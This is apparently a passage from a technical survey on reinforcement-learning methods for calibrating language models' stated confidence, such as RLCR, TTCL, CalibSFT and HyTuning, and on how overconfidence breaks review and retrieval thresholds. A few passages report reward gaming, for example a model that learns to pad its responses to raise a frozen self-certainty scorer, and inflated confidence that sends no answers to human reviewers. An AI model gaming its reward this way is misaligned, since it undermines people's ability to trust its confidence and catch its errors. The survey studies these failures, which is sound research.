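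CSR needs its correctness term for the same reason as RLCR. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama on the agreement term alone, accuracy fell from 19% to about 3% within 2,000 examples. Varied wrong answers satisfy that term perfectly. AUROC swung between 0.84 and 0.99 meanwhile, so it again looked excellent even though the model was nearly always wrong.

### When the model never states a low confidence

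Reinforcement learning can reward a stated confidence only if the model produces it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Each model stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and the stated values clustered at a few high numbers whether the answers were right or wrong.

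They show why this makes learning slow. Suppose the model chooses among a fixed list of confidence values, with a separate logit for each. If it states value i with probability πᵢ, and that value has an expected reward of uᵢ, the gradient for its logit is

πᵢ · (uᵢ − average reward)

A confidence value that the model rarely states gets a small gradient, even if it would get a much higher reward. Suppose the model is right 30% of the time but states a confidence of 0.95 in 98% of its responses and 0.3 in the rest. Under the Brier penalty, the average reward is −0.21 for stating 0.3 and −0.63 for stating 0.95. The gradient for 0.3 is only 0.008, compared with 0.106 if the model stated the two values equally often. Most groups of eight responses would also contain no 0.3.

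When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC didn't improve. The model kept using only a few confidence values and shifted between them, which corrected its average confidence without separating right answers from wrong ones. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Tan, Lin and colleagues' results contain a similar pattern. Their RLCR model had an ECE of 0.024 on Big-Math overall, but it was underconfident by 0.09 on the easy problems and overconfident by 0.19 on the hard ones. A model that can't fully judge how hard a problem is will always have some such pattern, but the pattern means a low overall ECE can hide serious overconfidence on the hardest problems.

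A model that starts out highly confident can learn to be less so. In the modified HotpotQA experiment, average stated confidence fell from about 0.81 before reinforcement learning to 0.48 after RLCR training, and AUROC rose to 0.747.

Wang, Luo and colleagues propose a remedy called CalibSFT, a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses per question and replaces each stated confidence with a target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 are right, right responses get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2. The average target is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, which equals the success rate.

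CalibSFT then selects equal numbers of responses for each target value, because 61% of the original targets were exactly 0 or 1. The model learns to state the target on all selected responses, but learns reasoning and answers only from the correct ones, so that it doesn't learn to imitate mistakes. This balancing changes the mix of responses, so the average target may no longer match the success rate. The later reinforcement learning has to correct any resulting error.

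Wang, Luo and colleagues report that CalibSFT lowered calibration error and improved discrimination, at similar accuracy, across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, including RLCR, DCPO and Rewarding Doubt. Damani and colleagues had mixed results when they fine-tuned their mathematics model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR. Its AUROC in mathematics rose from 0.67 to 0.78, but its accuracy on other kinds of questions was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the fine-tuning. They suspect that the fine-tuning made the model lose some of its knowledge.

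### The need for labels

All these methods require a label for whether each training answer is correct. In RLCR, this label, z, appears in both the correctness term and the Brier penalty. Rewarding Doubt uses the label to select between log q and log(1 − q), DCPO uses it to compute its targets, and CSR uses it to determine whether agreement earns or loses reward. CalibSFT requires labels even before reinforcement learning starts.

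None of these formulas can therefore directly replace a certainty-based reward where no labels exist. Using the majority answer as the label would make them computable, but a model would then earn the most reward by stating its chance of matching the majority. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time would earn the most by stating a confidence of 1.

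## Calibrating confidence with few labels or none

Treating the majority answer as correct ignores how many samples agreed. The same answer wins whether 20 of 32 samples agree or all 32 do, but a majority of only 20 is a reason for doubt. Test-Time Calibration Learning (TTCL), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, uses the level of agreement to train a model's stated confidence without an answer key.

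### How TTCL works

TTCL trains a model on the same questions it has to answer. Each response contains reasoning, an answer and a stated confidence. Training then has five steps:

1. Before any update, the model answers each question 32 times, and a cache stores the share of samples that gave each answer.
2. In each pass over the questions, the model writes 32 new responses to each. A response earns a correctness reward of 1 if its answer is the most frequent one in the cache, and 0 otherwise.
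3. The response also earns a calibration reward of −(c − s)², where c is its stated confidence and s is the cached share of its answer.
4. The software subtracts the group's mean from each reward, which gives two separate advantages. The correctness advantage updates only the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration advantage updates only the confidence tokens.
5. After the pass, the cache moves 1% of the way towards the shares in the new responses.

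If the final answer is 12 in 20 of the first 32 samples and 15 in the rest, the confidence targets are 0.625 for 12 and 0.375 for 15. A response that answers 15 with a stated confidence of 0.95 gets a calibration reward of −0.33. At a stated confidence of 0.4, the reward would be −0.0006.

TTCL's calibration reward has the same form as the Brier penalty in RLCR, but uses answer frequency instead of the true outcome. TTCL also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Bereket and Leskovec found to cause overconfidence.

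The separate updates stop a poorly stated confidence from penalising good reasoning, but they don't make the two parts independent. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the calibration reward alone, ECE was low but accuracy clearly suffered, presumably because the two parts depend on the same parameters.

### The loop that the cache is meant to break

Without a cache, the confidence targets would come from the current responses. The correctness reward makes the majority answer more frequent, which would raise that answer's confidence target and, in turn, the model's stated confidence. In the earlier odds formula example, a majority answer's share rose from 0.40 to 0.93 in three rounds, and a target equal to the current share would have risen with it. With TTCL's cache, the target would be only 0.41 after the same three rounds.

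In the run by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, this loop drove Qwen3-4B's stated confidence towards 1.0 on wrong answers to four AIME 2024 problems. That run took its targets from the current responses, so the model earned nearly the full reward for both its answer and its confidence. The four problems are selected cases, and the paper doesn't show results on them with the cache or report overall ECE without it, so it's unclear how much of TTCL's success comes from the cache.

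Separate evidence supports the first half of the loop, in which voting drives agreement. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, once with majority answers as labels and once with the true answers. Agreement among samples rose much faster with the majority labels. Soon after agreement reached its ceiling, at around step 125, accuracy stopped improving. Wilson and Huang found a much smaller difference, but they trained for only 20 steps, with a different model and different problems.

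Yang and colleagues give less weight to questions whose samples contain very few distinct answers (three or fewer among 32 samples). This and a change to how the votes are counted together raised accuracy from 22.1% to 23.5%. Training on the true answers gave 62.7%.

### How slowly the cache changes

TTCL makes 40 passes over the AIME problems and replaces 1% of the cache in each, so about 67% of the cache still comes from the untrained model at the end. For MATH500 and the factual questions, which get ten passes, about 90% does. TTCL thus mainly teaches a model to state how often its untrained version gave a particular answer.

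This limits overconfidence. Suppose a wrong answer starts with a share of 0.4 and the model gives it every time from the first pass on. The answer's confidence target would reach only 0.46 after ten passes and 0.60 after 40.

However, the cache doesn't stop the model from settling on the wrong answer. The most frequent answer in the cache rarely changes, so if it is wrong at the start, TTCL will usually reward it throughout. Training does make the model's confidence in that answer more accurate. One competition problem asks how many integers make an expression with logarithms a real number. The correct answer is 901, but Qwen3-4B overlooked 1 and 100 and answered 899 with a confidence of 0.95. After training, it made the same mistake with a confidence of 0.25.

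A slow cache can also cause underconfidence. If the share of samples giving the right answer rises from 0.3 to 1, the confidence target for that answer is still at most 0.37 after ten passes. On TriviaQA, training raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.9% to 50.2%, while its average stated confidence fell from 0.86 to 0.17. ECE improved from 0.451 to 0.335, but the model went from overconfident to underconfident.

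### Treating the majority answer as the truth

Zhang and colleagues also compared TTCL with the cruder training described earlier, which treats the majority answer as correct when it rewards stated confidence. The two methods' confidence targets differ most when votes are scattered. For example, a majority answer with a vote share of 0.3 has a target of 0.3 under TTCL but 1 under the cruder training.

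On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B had an ECE of 0.595 with the variant and 0.065 with TTCL. Its AUROC was 0.574 with the variant and 0.856 with TTCL, although accuracy was similar, at 26.7% and 28.3%. Across two models and four sets of questions, TTCL had the lower ECE and higher AUROC in all eight cases but the higher accuracy in only four, so its calibration advantage doesn't depend on finding more right answers.

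(For Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, the paper gives TTCL's ECE as 0.244 in this comparison and 0.367 in its main results. Both are far below the variant's 0.853.)

### TTCL's main results

Each cell in the table gives accuracy and then the ECE of stated confidence.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 80.6% / 0.155 | 20.4% / 0.739 | 8.6% / 0.859 | 15.6% / 0.789 |
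| Qwen3-4B, after TTCL | 86.6% / 0.029 | 28.3% / 0.065 | 10.6% / 0.155 | 17.0% / 0.257 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 84.4% / 0.183 | 21.7% / 0.753 | 9.6% / 0.873 | 24.1% / 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, after TTCL | 89.0% / 0.131 | 30.8% / 0.120 | 14.8% / 0.190 | 26.5% / 0.226 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before | 39.6% / 0.436 | 4.6% / 0.807 | 14.7% / 0.670 | 36.9% / 0.451 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after TTCL | 58.0% / 0.094 | 9.2% / 0.223 | 23.3% / 0.174 | 50.2% / 0.335 |

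ECE fell in all 24 pairings of a model with one of the eight benchmarks. AUROC rose in all 23 pairings where it is defined. It is undefined for Llama on AIME 2025 because Llama got no problems right, which left no right answers to compare with wrong ones. The label-free rewards for which Zhang and colleagues measured token-level confidence did not consistently lower ECE.

TTCL also did better on average than methods that estimate confidence without further training. The best of these was P(True), which prompts the model to judge whether its answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "True" as the confidence estimate. For Qwen3-4B, P(True) had an average ECE of 0.248 across four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 0.112 for TTCL.

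Labels would still have helped a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with RLCR on the same test questions and their answers, its average accuracy was 66%, compared with 53% for TTCL, and its average ECE was 0.028.

The comparison omits an obvious baseline that requires no training. TTCL's first step already produces 32 samples per question, so one could give the majority answer and report its share of the samples as the confidence. Answer frequency was fairly well calibrated in the Llama model that Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested on TriviaQA, before they trained it.

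Training could add the ability to estimate confidence well from a single response to a new question. But Zhang and colleagues measured calibration on the same questions they had trained the models on, after 10 to 40 passes through them, so the models may have partly memorised the target for each question. They also tested the trained models on other benchmarks, where performance held up, but those tests don't measure whether stated confidence is calibrated.

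### RLCR's weak transfer to factual questions

Calibration learned with labels may not carry over to a new subject, which is one argument for training on the target questions. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on about 14,100 mathematics problems and their answers. The ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.338 to 0.080 on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, but only from 0.873 to 0.730 on Natural Questions. On Natural Questions, the trained model was right 13% of the time and stated an average confidence of 0.86.

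Further training with TTCL on Natural Questions, without the answers, reduced this model's ECE to 0.290. Average confidence fell to 44% and accuracy rose to 15%, so the model was still substantially overconfident.

The RLCR training on mathematics didn't clearly help TTCL. When Zhang and colleagues applied TTCL to the original Qwen3-8B, ECE on Natural Questions was 0.190, lower than when they trained the model with RLCR first. Across two Qwen models and four sets of factual questions, skipping RLCR gave a lower ECE in five of eight cases.

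The paper's figures suggest that transfer in the other direction was much better, although the paper describes it as poor too. Qwen3-4B had an ECE of 0.286 on AIME 2024 after RLCR training on 10,000 factual questions, and 0.291 after training on mathematics. On MATH500, the factual training gave the better result, 0.114 against 0.158. Calibration can therefore transfer well from one subject to another without transferring well in the reverse direction.

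### What TTCL's guarantee covers

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on how far TTCL's objective can be from the ideal one. For a given question and response, let c be the stated confidence, s the answer frequency and p the probability that the response is right. TTCL minimises the average of (c − s)², while ideal training would minimise the average of (c − p)². The difference between the two squares is

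(c − s)² − (c − p)² = (p − s)(2c − s − p)

All three quantities are between 0 and 1, so the last factor is between −2 and 2. The two objectives therefore differ by at most 2ε, where ε is the average of |s − p|, the error from using answer frequency to estimate correctness.

Both objectives are between 0 and 1, so they cannot differ by more than 1, and the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.5. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, s is 1, p is 0 and ε is 1. Stating a confidence of 1 then gives the best possible value of TTCL's objective but the worst possible value of the ideal one.

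The bound can be weak even when TTCL would work perfectly. If a question has one fixed right answer, p is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose every answer has a frequency of 0.7 and 70% of the answers are right, so that answer frequency is perfectly calibrated. The average error is still 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the bound is 0.84. Errors on individual answers can cancel out across a group when calibration is measured, but they add up in ε.

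A further proposition in the paper shows that taking more samples gives a more accurate estimate of how often the model gives an answer. Treating that frequency as the chance that the answer is right is an assumption. It's most plausible when the model's mistakes are spread over many answers, as they may be when it guesses at an obscure date. It fails when the model repeats a common misconception it has learned.

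### Entropy as a target, with labels to set the scale

A few labels can test this assumption and correct the confidence level. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, March 2026) uses labels for this. Its method measures how much a model's sampled answers vary and trains the model to state a matching degree of doubt, rather than rewarding it for low entropy.

First, the untrained model answers each question several times. The software converts the answers into embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning, and computes how similar each pair is. It then computes the von Neumann entropy, −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ, from the eigenvalues λᵢ of the normalised similarity matrix. If all the answers mean the same thing, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two unrelated meanings, two eigenvalues are 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69.

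Outside information enters in the second step. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, compares answers to held-out questions with the known answers. The method then uses these correctness labels to fit the two numbers A and B in

u = 1/(1 + exp(−(A·entropy + B)))

where u is the probability that an answer is wrong. This procedure, called Platt scaling, doesn't change the order of the questions by entropy (as long as A is positive). The labels only set the level, so the method could probably manage with far fewer labels than RLCR.

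In the third step, GRPO trains the model to state an uncertainty close to u for an answer written in advance. The reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between the stated uncertainty and u, and any difference below 0.05 counts as 0.05. Since the targets come from a fixed model, they can't rise during training.

Jenane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They compared their targets with a Brier reward based on whether each answer was right. All three models in the table generate a written reflection before stating their uncertainty.

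| Training | ECE, factual questions | AUROC, factual questions | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Entropy targets | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

The entropy targets gave much better calibration, even on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, which weren't used in training. Discrimination was about the same with both rewards.

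The Brier reward may look worse here than it should. For each answer, GRPO compared 16 stated uncertainties against a single fixed outcome. Bereket and Leskovec found that dividing by the standard deviation in this situation pushes predictions to extremes. If Jenane and colleagues used GRPO in its usual form, the division would have harmed the Brier reward but not the entropy targets, because a fixed target favours the same stated value every time.

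Unlike TTCL's targets, the entropy targets depend only on the question, so a right and a wrong answer to the same question get the same target. The reward therefore can't teach the model which of its competing answers to trust.

### A hundred worked solutions alongside self-certainty

In *Less Data Approximates More*, Ma, Lee and colleagues (April 2026) developed HyTuning, which keeps the self-certainty reward and adds a small number of labelled examples to constrain it. They designed it for fields such as cybersecurity, where labels are expensive and confident mistakes are harmful. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 100 verified solutions with known answers and 3,000 unlabelled questions written by a larger model.

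On the unlabelled questions, HyTuning uses Intuitor's reward unchanged. On questions with a verified solution, it combines two objectives:

w · (self-certainty objective) + (1 − w) · (imitation of the verified solution)

The weight w depends on how much the model's confidence in its final answer rises during its reasoning. After each step, the software computes the log-probability of the answer the model eventually gave. It then averages the increases over all steps, counting decreases as zero, to get the progressive reasoning gain. The weight w rises with this gain and levels off at a chosen maximum.

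If the answer's probability goes from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 over three steps, the gain is 0.69. If it goes from 0.1 to 0.2, back to 0.1 and then to 0.8, the gain is 0.92, because the drop isn't subtracted but the full recovery is added. The score can therefore favour wavering over steady progress. It is also based on the model's own answer, so reasoning that builds confidence in a wrong answer gets a high weight too. In a blind evaluation by four experts, poorly supported reasoning was concentrated at low gains, but high gains didn't reliably indicate good reasoning.

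Ma and colleagues tested whether the model's most confident answers were its most reliable ones, using CyberMetric, a set of 500 cybersecurity questions. They scored the results with hAURC, a measure of the risk of error among the most confident answers, where lower is better. They derived confidence from the model's uncertainty across several sampled responses, giving more weight to the words that mattered most to the meaning.

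| Training | Top 20% | Top 10% | Top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 60.4 | 65.0 |
| Imitation of verified solutions | 31.3 | 28.3 | 23.8 |
| Intuitor | 24.9 | 25.4 | 28.3 |
| HyTuning | 17.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |

The risk increased with Intuitor as the selection narrowed to the most confident answers, but fell sharply with HyTuning. When Ma and colleagues used self-certainty as the measure of confidence, HyTuning's scores were still better than Intuitor's but stayed at about 12 for all three selections. Even by the more favourable measure, four of HyTuning's 25 most confident answers were wrong.

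These scores depend only on the order of the answers, so HyTuning could have the best score in the table and still be overconfident. Average self-certainty rose during its training too, though less than with Intuitor. HyTuning also had the 100 solutions that Intuitor lacked, so the comparison shows the value of combining the two kinds of data, not that self-certainty is safe to use alone.

### Matching stated confidence to the model's own consistency

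Another possible goal is for a model to report its own uncertainty honestly, whether or not that uncertainty is well calibrated. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues pursued this goal in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (June 2026). They call stated confidence faithful when it matches how consistently the model's other samples support the same claim. TTCL has essentially the same target, but it also assumes that consistency indicates correctness.

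Their method, RLMF, has the model state a confidence for every sentence. It also asks the model to predict what share of those confidences are faithful, which counts as being within 0.10 of the measured consistency. If F is the actual share and F′ the prediction, the quality of this self-assessment is

Z = 1 − (F′ − F)²

When a response is more faithful than the group average, RLMF multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z, where Z is higher when the model predicts its own faithfulness more accurately. If three of four confidences are faithful and the model predicts a share of 0.95, the multiplier is 1.96. A prediction of 0.25 is much less accurate but still gives 1.75. Any response with above-average faithfulness therefore gets most of the extra weight, however well the model judged itself.

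RLMF needs labeled answers because its reward also includes terms for correctness and for agreement between confidence and correctness. Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions about well-known and obscure entities, then tested on ten sets of questions from several fields. Their faithfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. The same training without the multiplier gave scores of 0.77 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen.

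The Brier scores in these experiments compare accuracy with the model's sampled consistency, not with its stated confidence. They improved from 0.33 to 0.26 for Llama and from 0.31 to 0.19 for Qwen. Without the multiplier, Llama's score was even better, at 0.20, so greater faithfulness didn't always come with better calibration. A model that gives the same wrong answer in every sample and states a confidence of 1 is perfectly faithful by this definition.

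## What overconfidence does to later uses of confidence

The harm from inflated confidence depends on how the confidence is used. A program may decline to answer, look up documents or call a person when confidence falls below a fixed threshold, and inflation can push answers over that threshold. Choosing the best of several answers or deciding which cases to check first depends only on how the confidences are ordered, so those choices would stay the same if every confidence moved halfway to 1.

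### A threshold before and after training

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers. It has a confidence of 0.95 in 600 of them, and 95% of those are right. It has a confidence of 0.6 in the other 400, and 60% of those are right. The model is perfectly calibrated and makes 30 + 160 = 190 errors.

Suppose also that each check adds a loss of 1, each undetected error adds a loss of 10, and reviewers correct every error they see. Checking is worthwhile when an answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong, so the best rule is to review every answer with confidence below 0.9. Reviewers check 400 answers and catch 160 of the 190 errors, for a total loss of 400 + 30 × 10 = 700.

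Training then raises confidence scores of 0.95 to 0.99 and scores of 0.6 to 0.93 without changing any answers. No score is below 0.9 any more, so reviewers see no answers and catch no errors, and the cost rises to 1,900. Checking every answer would cost only 1,000.

The order is unchanged, so a new threshold of 0.96 restores the original result. But someone has to check a sample of answers to find that threshold, because the confidences alone don't show where it belongs. In a random sample of 100, about 60 answers would come from the upper group, with three errors, and 40 from the lower group, with 16 errors. That difference is enough to place the threshold between the two groups.

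A rule based on rank, such as reviewing the least confident 40% of answers, would work without a new threshold. But it would send 40% of them to reviewers even if the questions became much harder or easier.

If training raises every confidence to 0.99, any threshold will either accept all the answers or send them all to review. Checking 400 answers at random would then catch 76 errors on average, compared with 160 before the training.

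| Confidence in the two groups | Threshold | Answers reviewed | Errors missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.6 | 0.9 | 400 | 30 | 700 |
| 0.99 and 0.93 | 0.9 | 0 | 190 | 1,900 |
| 0.99 and 0.93 | 0.96 | 400 | 30 | 700 |
| 0.99 for all | 0.9 | 0 | 190 | 1,900 |
| 0.81 for all, after rescaling | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

### What temperature scaling can repair

Temperature scaling corrects the level of confidence with a single number, T. It divides a model's logits by T before the softmax, so a T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Developers choose the T that makes the probabilities fit a set of labelled answers best. For a single confidence c, the equivalent is to divide its log-odds, log(c/(1 − c)), by T. This never changes the order of the answers. (With more than two options, dividing the logits can reorder confidence between questions, because the result depends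 on all the logits.)

Temperature scaling divides all the log-odds by one number, T, so it can fully undo inflation only if training multiplied them all by the same factor. If that factor had been six, 0.6 would have become 0.92 and 0.95 almost exactly 1, and a T of 6 would restore both. But in the example with 0.99 and 0.93, the best T is about 2.2, which gives 0.89 and 0.76. Both are below 0.9, so reviewers would have to check everything. Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to the log-odds, recovers 0.95 and 0.6.

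If every answer has a confidence of 0.99, the best T is about 3.2, which lowers every confidence to 0.81. The model is then perfectly calibrated, and the cost falls from 1,900 to 1,000. Lowering it back to 700 would take new information about which answers are wrong.

A model's responses sometimes contain information about which answers are correct that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. In mathematics, the stated confidence of Damani and colleagues' RLVR model ranked answers slightly worse than chance (AUROC 0.47), but a classifier they trained on labelled answers did much better on the same responses.

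### Choosing among several answers

The evidence below on selection and voting comes from models that had not been trained on their own certainty or votes. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) tests the score Intuitor uses as its reward in best-of-N selection, where a model writes N responses and the software keeps the one with the highest score. The table shows accuracy on MATH for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

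| Method | 8 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy response | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| Response with the highest self-certainty | 54.6% | 56.7% |
| Answer with the highest average self-certainty | 46.9% | 32.9% |
| Majority vote | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| Vote weighted by rank | 58.9% | 64.1% |

Selecting a response by self-certainty helped, but majority vote worked better. Choosing the answer with the highest average self-certainty worked badly, and sampling more responses made it worse. This is probably because an answer that appears only once is judged on a single score, so one response with unusually high self-certainty can win, and larger samples contain more of these rare answers.

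The rank-weighted vote avoids this problem. If r is a response's rank by self-certainty, with 1 the highest, it casts

(N − r + 1)^p votes

for its answer. When p is 0, this is an ordinary majority vote, and a very large p lets the top response decide. Suppose the two most certain of five responses answer 12 and the other three answer 15. With p = 1, the answer 12 wins by 5 + 4 = 9 votes to 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. With p = 0.3, 15 wins by 3.6 to 3.1.

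Kang and colleagues used ranks because adding up the scores would make the result depend on their scale. Inflation that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change their ranks, so it can't affect this vote. The gain over majority vote was small, with an average accuracy over four benchmarks of 56.5% against 56.2%, even using the best of four values of p.

Selecting answers by confidence is more useful when matching answers can't be counted, as with computer programs, which are rarely identical. On LiveCodeBench, choosing the program with the highest self-certainty beat greedy decoding for both models tested.

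Kang and colleagues also found that self-certainty hardly varied with response length, and concluded that a model couldn't raise it by writing longer, meaningless reasoning. But they tested a fixed model. When Zhao and colleagues later trained a model against a frozen scorer, it learned to raise its score by padding its responses. A score that works well for selecting responses can therefore still fail as a training reward.

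Damani and colleagues tested confidence-weighted voting on their RLCR model, whose training rewarded calibrated confidence. Each response added its stated confidence to the total for its answer. Averaged over seven datasets, this method was more accurate than a majority vote or picking the response with the highest stated confidence. It also beat two methods based on token probabilities. The test used only the RLCR model, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depended on calibration.

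Weighted voting depends on the confidence values themselves as well as their order. If two responses give one answer with a confidence of 0.4 each, and a third gives another answer with 0.9, the third wins by 0.9 to 0.8. If training raises these confidences to 0.93 and 0.99, the pair wins by 1.86 to 0.99. As all the weights approach 1, the method becomes a plain majority vote, which still works but loses the benefit of weighting.

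### Deciding when to look something up

A system that retrieves documents when a model's confidence is low depends directly on the level of that confidence. Xie and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Instruct answer TriviaQA questions from memory, then measured its confidence by asking it whether the answer was correct. If confidence was below a threshold, the system retrieved documents and the model answered again. The system kept whichever answer had the higher confidence.

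The model had not been trained on its own certainty, but its developer had trained it with reinforcement learning. The table compares it with the same model after supervised fine-tuning. Gains are in percentage points over answering from memory.

| Threshold | Retrieval, before fine-tuning | Gain | Retrieval, after fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.0% | 9.1 | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 29.0% | 10.2 | 57.6% | 18.8 |
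| 0.9 | 30.6% | 10.6 | 83.5% | 19.7 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 17.8 | 100% | 19.8 |

Before fine-tuning, moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 hardly changed how often the system retrieved documents, because only about 6% of answers had confidence in that range. About 69% were at 0.9 or above, although only 54% of all answers were right, so even at the highest threshold tested, the system didn't retrieve documents for many questions where they would have helped.

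The original model's confidence was mainly just too high, since it still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83. When each model retrieved documents for about a fifth of the questions, the original gained 7.9 points and the fine-tuned model gained 8.3. A threshold above 0.9 might have given the original model much of the missing control over retrieval. The fine-tuning data also included TriviaQA, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

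### Deciding whether an agent should continue

An agent takes many actions before anyone knows whether it has succeeded, so it needs a confidence that predicts the final outcome. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state this confidence at every step. The main test used ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The rewards used the Brier score to compare each step's confidence with the outcome of the whole attempt.

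The agent completed about 20% of attempts both before and after training. Before training, among the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, 49% belonged to successful attempts. After training with each of four versions of the calibration reward, this share was between 56% and 66%. It was 47% for a control rewarded only for the right output format. Confidence was therefore already useful for choosing which attempts to continue, and rewarding calibration made it somewhat more useful.

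ECE improved far more, falling from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from lowering confidence to reflect how rarely the agent succeeds. Average confidence over all steps was 0.48 before training and at most 0.16 afterwards, while only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. That share is below the 20% success rate because failed attempts have more steps. Before training, a fixed confidence threshold would have been badly misplaced, even though ranking steps by confidence was informative.

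When the system attempted only the half of the tasks that the agent was most confident about early on, it succeeded on 36% of them before training and no more afterwards. The training mainly helped the agent recognise hopeless tasks sooner. Before training, the agent stated a confidence of exactly 0.50 at the first step of all 64 tasks in one test, so no threshold could have separated the tasks at that point.

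Hathidara also trained the model on recorded attempts in three environments. Stated confidence became a better predictor of success in all three, but the average entropy of the agent's tokens fell about sixfold and stopped being useful. In two environments, token-level certainty predicted success worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.40 and 0.43. Some of this may reflect each step's position in the attempt, which together with output length strongly predicted success. A control system that kept using token-level certainty after this training would have favoured the wrong steps.

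### Thresholds after certainty-based training

Models trained on their own certainty can have such high confidence that ordinary thresholds flag few errors. Qwen3-4B-Base, which Zhang and colleagues tested after negative-entropy training, had a mean token-level confidence of 0.978 on AIME 2024 but an accuracy of only 14.6%. Its confidence was on average 0.022 below 1, and any response below 0.9 is more than 0.1 below 1, so at most 22% of responses can be below 0.9. A system that accepted every response at 0.9 or above would therefore accept at least 78% of them, and at most 19% of the accepted responses would be right.

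Mean confidence before training was 0.926, so by the same calculation, at most 74% of responses could have been below 0.9. The actual share may have been much lower, so this doesn't show how many responses training raised above the threshold.

Fitting a new threshold on easier problems probably wouldn't help much. After training, the model's mean confidence on MATH500 was also 0.978, but 77.2% of its answers there were right. A threshold that accepted most MATH500 answers would probably accept most AIME answers too, although the error rate on AIME was nearly four times as high.

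A threshold can also go out of date during training. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on AMC problems without labels and saw its token-level confidence scores drift upwards until about step 100. To make old scores comparable with new ones, they fitted two bell curves to the scores at each step and shifted the old scores by the change in the midpoint between the curves. If the midpoint moves from 12 to 15, each old score rises by 3.

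This correction needs no labels, but it assumes that right answers tend to fall in the higher-scoring group. If training has made the model equally certain of right and wrong answers, the midpoint does not separate them.

Confidence-weighted voting still helped a little during this kind of training. Choosing the training labels by weighted instead of plain votes raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on three problem sets from 51.6% to 52.5%.

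### Choosing which questions to label

A team that can get only a few labels might use them on the questions where the model is least certain. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this during majority-vote training on mathematics. At each step, the model received the true answers to about 20% of the questions, and most of the methods tested used the majority answer as the label for the rest. The table gives average accuracy over six sets of test problems.

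| How questions were chosen for labelling | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions labelled | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| At random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| By entropy of the answers | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| By probability of the responses | 22.2% | 32.7% | 36.2% |
| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All questions labelled | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Using entropy or probability to choose which questions to label was no better than choosing at random in some cases and only slightly better in others. One reason is that uncertainty doesn't show whether a label would change anything. Suppose five of eight responses give one answer and three give another. The entropy is the same whichever answer is right, but the true label changes nothing if the majority is right and reverses the sign of every advantage in the group if the other answer is right.

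Wang and colleagues measure this difference as the distance between the advantages computed from the true answer and those computed from the majority answer. Their method, CARE, has to estimate this distance before the label is available. One classifier predicts whether the majority answer is right, using the model's internal activations, response lengths and the spread of its answers. A second estimates how much a label would change the advantages. Both classifiers learn from the labels collected so far.

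CARE also discards unlabelled questions that it flags as unreliable, which accounts for some of its advantage. A comparison method that used the true distances to choose which questions to label, but trained on the majority answers for all the others, did worse than CARE on all three models. Methods that chose questions at random or by uncertainty also improved when they trained only on the labelled questions. Discarding likely errors can therefore matter as much as choosing the right questions to label.

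### A second round of self-training

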